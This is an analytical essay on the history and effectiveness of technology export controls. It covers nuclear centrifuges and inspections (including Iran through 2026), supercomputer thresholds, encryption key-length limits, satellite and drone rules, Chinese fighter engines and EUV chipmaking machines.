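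Kemp concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became capable of producing centrifuges. The remaining barrier is the difficulty of running a research programme, which he thought had held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He wanted governments to address the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, such as prestige and threats from their neighbours.

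He put this more strongly in the MIT News interview, where he said there was "really no way" to stop countries from making suitable centrifuges. The article's abstract argues only that *if* states can now do this alone and in secret, institutions focused on technology will be inadequate. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* interprets him as asking for a change of balance, not an end to controls. The milder version fits the evidence better, because after the two years it takes to develop a centrifuge, a state still has to build many of them, run them together, find uranium and design a weapon. His best evidence about motives is that most of the countries that mastered the centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Export controls can't explain that restraint, though American alliances may explain a good part of it.

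### Khan's customers

Even if nearly any state could build a centrifuge, Libya, Iran and North Korea went to Khan. Montgomery argues that they wanted a shortcut and doubted their own industry, but that the shortcut slowed them down. Pakistan had planned a simpler machine, and switching to Khan's stolen design forced it to change all its enrichment plans, which is part of why its centrifuge took six years. Libya and Iran received the same difficult design, along with used and broken parts. Khan said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a replacement based on a new design until 2009.

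Buying from the network also made its customers easier to detect. They all used the same parts, so anyone who learned what Khan was shipping knew what to look for elsewhere. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. They tracked a cargo from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had it intercepted in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that year. Knowledge of the common design later helped the people who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus.

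Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation on balance. North Korea is a difficult case for this view because it chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts at home by 2009. He replies that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward. Iran is a harder case. Its programme began with foreign blueprints and components, and it had kept the work secret for more than 15 years when it confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. If buying from Khan exposed Iran, the exposure took many years. Burr notes that scholars still dispute whether the purchases gave Iran a real head start.

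Khan's help may have slowed Pakistan, as Montgomery says, but only compared with countries that, as Kemp points out, quickly developed a simpler centrifuge on their own. Supply controls are therefore most useful against a state that buys from abroad. Even when they fail to stop a purchase, a suspicious order can warn intelligence services, whereas a state that makes everything itself places no such orders. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested they were for centrifuges, and Montgomery thinks governments could have made better use of that warning.

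### Iraq and wider inspection

Iraq bought equipment abroad, but suppliers still missed most of what it was doing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, roughly the access General Groves had thought necessary in 1946. They found that Iraq's main enrichment method was an electromagnetic one from the Manhattan Project. Other countries had abandoned it as wasteful, and much of the information about it was public. Iraq was also working on centrifuges with designs and parts from German engineers and firms.

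Governments reacted by tightening export controls, with the suppliers' dual-use list of 1992, and by widening inspection. The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that accepts an Additional Protocol must report not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts and exports of trigger-list equipment. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also swab surfaces, and laboratories can find traces of uranium in the swabs long after a government has removed the equipment.

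The spread of enrichment technology therefore led to stronger inspection as well as stricter denial. But the Additional Protocol is voluntary, although more than 140 states have accepted one, and it does not let inspectors search a country at random. They can visit an undeclared place only to resolve a question, which often comes from another government's intelligence. Iraq might have refused the protocol in the 1980s, and inspectors had unlimited access there in 1991 only because it had lost a war.

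### The exemption for India

The suppliers' full-scope rule of 1992 was aimed at countries like India, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India tested weapons again in 1998. In September 2008, 34 years after India's first test, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule at the request of the United States.

In return, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. It also accepted a version of the Additional Protocol and repeated its promise not to test. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied and so were already under safeguards or due to be, which meant the new commitment covered eight. The eight power reactors left out of the agreement and the weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. Critics objected that India would get the benefits of the treaty without its obligations,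 and that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs.

Goswami calls the Indian–American nuclear agreement an admission of defeat, which is fair as far as the bomb is concerned. Denial had not stopped India from building one, and the bargain did not require India to give it up. But denial was still hurting India's civilian nuclear industry. India has little good uranium, and in 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. The suppliers could therefore trade fuel for the extra inspection.

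### Iran, from agreement to referral

The July 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was also based on the fact that a state had already mastered the technology. Iran could keep enriching, but only to 3.67 percent and with about 5,000 centrifuges, compared with some 19,000 installed before, and it had to keep its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kilograms. Inspectors monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol. It could buy items on the suppliers' lists through a channel that the Security Council supervised. In exchange, the other governments lifted sanctions. The agreement was meant to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for one bomb.

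The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a nearly pure case of conditional cooperation, and the leader, the United States, was the first to leave it. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching to 60 percent, a level that needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons.

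Inspectors had also found uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran failed to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent at that point, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms per bomb, so this would be enough for ten weapons after further enrichment.

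The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants and ended the inspections that other governments had relied on to know how much uranium Iran had. Iran had declared a further plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)). The visit never happened, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Later that month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, citing its failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA (2025)). A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

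The dispute over Iran dominated the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference in New York that spring. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on a final document and did not put the eight-page draft to the delegates. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats there said the Americans insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on inspected Iranian facilities.

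The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime", though the treaty remains in force. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the format, because the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also each broke down over a single regional dispute. This explanation is reasonable for 2015, when the issue was a proposed meeting on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 dispute was closer to the treaty's main bargain, since it concerned a member that had broken its safeguards obligations and two nuclear-armed states that had bombed that member's inspected plants.

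In June 2026 the warring sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council.

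Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. By then the agency had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months, although it aims to detect any diversion of such uranium within one month. The gap does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it. The Western governments said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn military strikes on the sites. He added that Iran had built its underground facilities because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

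## Computers, encryption, satellites and drones: controls overtaken by foreign supply

Computers go out of date in a few years, so a government that wants to control them has to choose a level of performance and keep raising it as ordinary machines catch up. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, can keep much the same list for decades, because a centrifuge designed in the 1960s still enriches uranium.

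Until the mid-1980s an American firm needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Washington began exempting personal computers in January 1985 because factories around the world were making them in huge numbers. Supercomputers were easier to control because only American and Japanese firms competed to make the best ones. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate exports of about ten models, which they listed by name. Some foreign buyers had to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, software that logged its use, and limits on who could go near it.

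### A test for a computer threshold

In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the American government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged that controls on powerful computers had worked remarkably well during the Cold War. They examined whether any control still made sense. Officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), calculated from the hardware without running a program. The three argued that a sensible limit had to lie between two values on this scale.

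The lower line marks the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control. A model becomes uncontrollable when it is small and cheap, is made in the thousands, is sold by many dealers, or can be expanded with more processors after purchase. If a hostile country can build a more powerful computer itself, that computer sets the line instead. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new model stayed controllable for two years, but acknowledged that one year might be more accurate for some workstations.

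The upper line comes from military needs. The researchers asked people who ran defence programs for the least powerful computer that could do each job. They then looked for important jobs that needed computers just above the lower line, because a limit set above those computers would leave them uncontrolled.

In mid-1995 the lower line stood at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military uses, including sonar development and some radar processing, began at about 7,000. Another, including battlefield weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But the study projected that the lower line would reach about 7,600 in 1997, making the first group impossible to control, and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. No threshold is useful once the lower line has passed every military use that matters.

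The upper line also moves, down when better software lets a smaller computer do the same job and up when bigger computers make new uses possible. By 1995, many of the classic reasons for control no longer applied. A country could design a working atomic bomb on computers whose export could not be controlled, and linked workstations could do a good deal of code-breaking. American engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

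The lower line is easier to measure because anyone can read sales catalogues. The upper line rests on what American engineers said they needed, but engineers with poor hardware may need less computing power because they sometimes write more efficient programs. The study left it to the intelligence agencies to decide which foreign countries could actually use the machines.

### The American limits, 1991–2002

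The American government raised its limit many times. From 1996, the figures in this table applied to about fifty countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel.

| Announced or agreed | Limit (Mtops) | How it compared with what buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | American workstations were passing it by early 1993 |
| Late 1993 | 1,500 | Uncontrollable machines reached 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
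| October 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | The lower line was due to reach 7,600 in 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Linked ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Still far below 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone | Still far below 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Above the best known linked systems |
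| January 2002 | 190,000 | Only one of ten named manufacturers made such a machine |

Sources differ on some dates. McLoughlin and Fergusson place the 195 limit in 1992, when the Commerce Department defined it in a regulation, but the United States and Japan had agreed on it in the spring of 1991. A government notice, *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), describes a rise from 28,000 directly to 190,000 in December 2003. This changed the general control list to match a Wassenaar decision from the previous year, but American exporters had been using the 190,000 limit for sales to Russia and China since March 2002 under a licence exception.

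The supercomputer threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 in under eleven years, an almost thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. Officials still usually raised it too late. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. In 1993 an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton in person because her company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. By mid-1995 the legal limit was about a third of the computing performance anyone could buy.

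The October 1995 change fits the test best. The new civilian limit of 7,000 was above the lower line and at the edge of the first military group. GAO, Congress's audit office, later called the Stanford study a key element in the decision. But the study had recommended that the government review the limit every year, and it stayed at 7,000 until 1999, about two years after the researchers expected it to expire.

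By then buyers could also get around the controls by linking, or "clustering", ordinary computers so that each one worked on part of a problem. In December 2000 GAO reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, and called the whole system of control "ineffective". An earlier study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops. That was the limit in force, so on paper the controls no longer restricted the computing power needed for any of them.

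A cluster of personal computers is good at problems that split into separate pieces and poor at those whose pieces must constantly exchange data. Goodman and colleagues found that a planned towed sonar array would need at least 120,000 Mtops, and that computers with many parallel processors handled this sort of work at only 10 percent efficiency. Aircraft and submarines also have no room for racks of personal computers. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, but the State Department thought clusters had made control hopeless, according to GAO.

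Each side was partly right, because Mtops was the wrong measure. It gave a compact military computer the same score as a much bulkier machine with the same theoretical speed. A narrower control on small, rugged computers for ships and aircraft might have lasted longer, though nobody seems to have studied whether it would.

Unlike the earlier increases, the last one ran ahead of the market. In December 2001 the White House justified the 190,000 limit by saying that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. GAO checked by telephone and found that in May 2002 only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the change, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign availability. The 2002 limit is therefore poor evidence of how much computing power had become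 uncontrollable by then, but it does show how a government that has been late several times may start accepting the industry's word.

President Clinton had said in January 2001 that he favoured ending these controls altogether, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. The unit they used to measure computer performance has since been dropped, but American limits on AI chips again use a performance threshold.

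### American chips in foreign computers

The supply that overtook the computer controls came largely from American firms, whose processors went into cheap computers everywhere. In September 1998, American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign rivals in the restricted countries. Japan's makers competed mainly at the very top of the market, and two of its three large firms sold nothing to those countries. One German company had sold a few machines there.

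In the 1980s India wanted a powerful Cray supercomputer for weather research, but the United States would sell it only a less powerful model, under safeguards. The Indian government responded by setting up a centre in 1988 to build its own supercomputers. The centre completed the first, the Param 8000, in 1991 by connecting many British-made processors, and later models used American ones. GAO reported that American energy officials put the Param computers at about 2,000 Mtops in 1998, though India had refused to let them run tests.

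Denial did push India to build a computer industry, as its leaders say, but it did not bring India level with the United States. In the same year, an ordinary Indian company could import an American machine rated at up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence. China's Galaxy and Dawning computers began at about 2,500 Mtops, and according to one American official, Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. These countries had learned to build computers using chips they still could not make themselves.

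Russia and China also obtained American computers without Washington's approval. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov acquired 16 IBM computers after the United States had refused it a licence. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute, and China sent it back in 1997. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers in January 2002, some of them on machines too old to be worth checking. Security conditions that had been practical for one Cray in one building made little sense for thousands of servers.

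The supercomputer controls held for roughly a decade after the 1984 agreement. In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer still thought them workable, but "much weaker than in the past" (*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*). Mass-produced components made the controls ineffective, and the government responded by raising the limits until they affected few buyers.

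### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government treated encryption software as a munition, like tanks, because it would lose intelligence if foreigners used codes that its National Security Agency (NSA) could not break. The control depended mainly on the length of the key. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try.

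In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to search 100 billion keys an hour and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Trying every key would have taken about eleven hours. A 56-bit key, the American government standard at the time, has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same workstations would have needed about 80 years to try them all. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a specialized machine that cost less than $250,000, which showed that secrecy required even longer keys.

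Encryption with longer keys was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies spread abroad over the internet almost at once. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, since the export rules did not cover books. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and produced a working program without anyone exporting a disk. The State Department had already told Phil Karn, an American engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption code but needed permission to send the same code on a floppy disk.

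Some courts were also beginning to question the licensing rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that computer code was speech and that the rules unlawfully restrained it, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The full court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first, so Bernstein won no final precedent. Other judges had sided with the government, so the lawsuits added pressure but did not settle whether the rules were lawful.

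American companies complained most about lost sales. Netscape had to give foreign customers a browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could have 128-bit keys. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. More than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have ended most of the controls.

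The government gave way in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports for two years if the exporter promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to obtain the key. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to most customers after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

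Key recovery was an attempt at conditional cooperation, in which foreign buyers would get good encryption and Washington would keep a way to decrypt their data. It had little chance of success because a German or Israeli product came without that condition, and few foreign companies wanted encryption that American officials could unlock.

Inspection could not have made the controls work. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but copying a program leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. An inspector who found and deleted one copy would learn nothing about the others. The government could watch only the sellers who had something to lose, which meant domestic companies.

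Goswami labels the encryption controls a "hollow threat". That is fair if they were meant to keep strong codes from hostile governments, which could get them from the start. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. The 40-bit rule kept weak encryption in ordinary products for perhaps eight years, and the NSA may have valued that delay more than it could say in public. The rule also left Americans with weaker encryption, because some firms shipped the weak version to everyone to avoid making two.

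### Satellites without American parts

The United States tightened its controls on communications satellites while relaxing the others. American companies had been launching satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After two of these launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped work out why. Satellite launch rockets have much in common with long-range missiles. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, allegations that the two firms had given China sensitive technology led to the creation of a congressional committee in 1998. Both firms later paid to settle the government's charges.

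Before the committee reported, Congress moved all communications satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. This put them under the arms-trafficking rules known as ITAR, which apply to a part wherever it goes. If a French company put one American munitions-list component in a satellite, it needed American permission to sell the satellite or launch it from another country. The United States refused permission for sales to China and launches from there.

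The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, offered an "ITAR-free" satellite, and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005. The European Space Agency paid for work on European components to replace American ones. China developed its own large communications satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

The American share of the market fell. Reformers in Congress often cited a drop from 73 percent of satellite exports in 1995 to about 25 percent in 2005. *The Economist* reported a fall from 83 percent of commercial satellite manufacturing in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. The two sets of figures measure different things, and the first begins four years before the rule took effect.

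It is hard to say how much of this the rule caused. Telecommunications companies had borrowed too much in the 1990s and stopped ordering satellites when the boom ended. European firms had merged and improved, and would have taken some business anyway. Operators around the world ordered only about twenty large satellites in a normal year, so two contracts could move a country's share by ten points. When the Commerce Department surveyed American space companies, they blamed export controls for $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012, though they had an incentive to overestimate. That sum is substantial, but modest for an industry that earned several billion dollars a year from making satellites.

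The "ITAR-free" satellite is better evidence. Its only selling point over an ordinary European satellite was that it needed no American permission, and customers bought it. But it was less independent than the label suggested. Thales Alenia gave up the product line in 2013, after the State Department concluded that some parts from American suppliers had been under control all along. One supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million over unauthorised exports.

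In January 2013 Congress let the President move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and most communications satellites returned to it in November 2014. The ban on exports to China stayed. The strict rule had lasted fifteen years, and how much it achieved against China is doubtful. The Long March rockets, which the American engineers had been accused of helping with, flew without a failure from late 1996 until 2009. China may have kept some benefit from the engineers' earlier advice, which no later rule could take back. But the ban did keep nearly all Western commercial satellites off those rockets. The reform was mostly meant to spare American firms and their allies a restriction that Congress had aimed at China.

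### Armed drones and the missile rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an agreement among seven Western powers not to help other countries build missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. It now has 35 members and, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is not binding. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 1987, an unmanned aircraft with that range and payload meant something like a cruise missile, which flies once and explodes. The rule later also covered the American Reaper, a large drone that fires its weapons and returns to base.

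The United States sold armed Reapers to Britain and a few other close allies but refused most countries that asked. China had never joined the regime, and its companies sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nigeria, among others. Jordan turned to China after the United States refused to sell it even an unarmed Predator. By 2019 Jordan was trying to sell its Chinese drones, which suggests they were a poor substitute. If so, the American controls were more useful than the number of Chinese sales implies. But a mediocre drone was often enough for a government that wanted to hit lightly armed rebels.

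Turkey's case is stranger because it has been a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1997. It wanted armed American drones and could not get them, so it developed its own. The Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the regime's 500-kilogram threshold, so Turkey could export it without breaking its commitments. Azerbaijan used it against Armenia in 2020, Ukraine used it against Russia in 2022, and more than thirty countries have ordered it. The regime had set its threshold to cover systems that could carry a nuclear warhead, which left out the smaller drones that were changing wars.

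Turkey's TB2 drone used a Canadian camera and targeting system, which gave Canada a chokepoint. Canada suspended exports of the system in October 2020, after the drones appeared over Nagorno-Karabakh, but Turkey fitted a Turkish system instead and kept selling the drones.

The United States then loosened its export policy to match the market. In July 2020 the first Trump administration said it would no longer apply the presumption of denial to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which includes the Reaper. India signed for 31 aircraft of the Reaper family in 2024. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and reinterpreted the regime so that the State Department would review large drones as it reviews crewed military aircraft. The United States did not ask the other members to rewrite the guidelines, which would have required every member's agreement, including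 Russia's.

Supporters of the change argue that a country that buys an American drone depends on American training and spare parts and must accept American terms on its use, whereas China imposes fewer terms on its customers. This is a reasonable argument for selling to a government that would otherwise buy a similar drone elsewhere, but the sale gives Washington less leverage than it would have fifteen years earlier, when there were fewer sellers. Critics worry more about the precedent. They argue that if the United States can decide by itself that a large drone is an aircraft and not a missile, Russia can reinterpret the rules to allow something more dangerous.

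## Where denial has lasted: jet engines and chipmaking machines

A government that could not buy an American drone could make do with a Chinese or Turkish one. Modern fighter engines and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips are much harder to replace, because very few companies can make either. China has had more money and talent for this work than most countries trying to catch up, but it still needed decades to develop the engines and has not yet succeeded with the chipmaking machines.

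### Too complex to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argued against the view, held by many scholars of international relations, that followers have an advantage because they can copy what worked and skip the leader's failed experiments. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for instance, had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial industry. He continued the debate in *Correspondence* (2019), which appeared in the same journal, International Security.

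Andrea and Mauro Gilli accept that copying weapons was fairly easy around 1900, but they argue that it has since become harder, partly because weapons have more parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part may interfere with any other, and n parts make n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work, growing from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

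A country therefore needs an advanced arms industry before it can copy an advanced weapon. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering good aircraft engines within a year of starting work on them. Few civilian factories could do that now, because their own products don't require supersonic wind tunnels or stealth coatings. The knowledge is also spread among more people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector could explain only a small part of the newer plane.

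Much of this knowledge is tacit, and even the leader can lose it. When the United States needed to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Resuming production took ten years and more than $90 million.

The article's main evidence is a comparison of two attempts at copying. Britain's Dreadnought of 1906 made every earlier battleship obsolete. Germany had only about a decade of serious experience building warships, and its naval chief had obstructed turbine research, yet it matched the new ship in three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

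China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with much more help. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. Its J-20 entered service in 2017 without the engines its designers had planned, and with features that made it easier to detect than the American F-22. The Gillis estimate that the J-20 is only 14 to 20 percent cheaper than the F-22. Their own figures, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give 16 to 30 percent, which is still a modest saving for a worse aircraft.

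These facts show that China found no shortcut, but it wasn't necessarily slow. The F-22 also took about twenty years to go from project start to service, and China began with a much weaker aircraft industry. Nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without the stolen designs. Japan's F-2 fighter is better evidence that complexity itself is the obstacle. Japan was rich and technically advanced and had decades of American cooperation, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

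Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, made a different objection in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (The Diplomat, 2019). He thought the Gillis had a strong case about the most advanced systems, but pointed out that much of the military technology that spreads, such as cruise missiles, is easier to master. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that military platforms need near-perfection, since even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. That is true when the fighter carries a pilot, but a cruise missile flies once and its owner can tolerate a few failures, so Farley's objection stands. The Gillis' original article had itself described missiles as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated.

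### Why fighter engines take decades

Turbine blades sit in the hottest part of a jet engine, and spinning pulls on them with enormous force. Ordinary metal is made of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. Engine makers avoid this by casting each blade as a single crystal. A rival who obtains a blade can measure it and analyse the alloy, but still has to work out how to pour and cool the metal. China's early batches often failed because of impurities and internal cracks, according to Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026).

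Assembly is just as demanding, since a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole engine. Engineers then have to test the engine, and a fault that appears only after several hundred hours of running takes that long to find. The repair needs testing too. More money can pay for more test stands, but it can't shorten the test runs. Gilli and Gilli report that China spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and that one exploded in a ground test in 2015.

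China had foreign help with jet engines. British companies sold it engine technology in the 1970s, and Russians helped after the Soviet collapse, according to Holderness's CSIS paper *Powering Proliferation*. Western governments banned arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but Russia sold it complete fighters and engines. Meanwhile, China was developing its own engine, the WS-10.

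| Year | Progress of the WS-10 |
|---|---|
| 1987 | China formally approves the project |
| 2001–2002 | The engine first flies in a fighter, with a Russian engine beside it for safety |
| 2005 | It receives certification |
| About 2009 | It becomes standard on the J-11B, but the air force rejects the first batch and has Russian engines fitted |
| 2018 | Three of the four J-20s at China's main air show fly with Russian engines |
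| 2022 | State television shows it on a J-15, a fighter for aircraft carriers |
| 2025 | State television shows a new J-15T, a later version, with Russian engines |
| 2026 | A J-15T arrives at the air show with two WS-10s |

Early Chinese WS-10 engines sometimes failed after a few dozen hours of flight. At one point Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the engines of the Russian fighter that China was copying. Reuters' *Not top gun yet China struggles with warplane engine technology* (2016) found Russian engines on many Chinese warplanes, and China had just agreed to buy 24 more Russian fighters.

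The naval version took longest because salt air and carrier landings are hard on an engine. Pictures from 2025 show that The Drive's *China's J-15 Naval Fighter Is Now Powered By Locally Made Engines* was premature in taking the 2022 pictures to suggest full confidence in the WS-10 at sea. UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that the newer versions of the J-10, J-16, J-20 and J-35 had all changed to Chinese engines by late 2026. China had relied on Russian engines for its modern fighters for about thirty years.

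The WS-15, the more powerful engine that the J-20's designers wanted, came later still. It first flew in a J-20 in January 2022, alongside an older engine. The first production J-20 with two WS-15s flew on 27 December 2025, according to *Китай направи пробив*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud based on the website Military Watch. *Полноценное пятое поколение*, on the Russian defence site VPK.name, credits the WS-15 with over 18 tonnes of thrust, compared with about 15.8 for the F-22's engine. The evidence for series production is video and photographs of a newly built aircraft whose nozzle shape matches the WS-15's. Pictures cannot show thrust or how long the engine runs between overhauls, a weakness of earlier Chinese engines. If the reports are right, China has fielded an engine in the same class as the F-22's twenty years after the F-22 entered service.

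Western export controls probably explain little of that gap. China could always buy decent engines from Russia, so the controls denied it only the best engines and the Western help that might have taught it to make them. India's experience suggests that the difficulty of the work mattered more. India began developing a fighter engine at about the same time as China and has fallen behind, although the United States let it buy American engines for its home-built fighter.

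### The only maker of EUV machines

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres for their finest work, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors that take months to make. Even a very good mirror loses about 30 percent of the light, which leaves just under 3 percent after ten reflections. A slightly worse set of mirrors can therefore make the machine too slow for a factory.

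The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. They cost around $250 million each, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım*, building them takes hundreds of thousands of components and more than 800 partner organisations. The German company Zeiss supplies the optics. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019.

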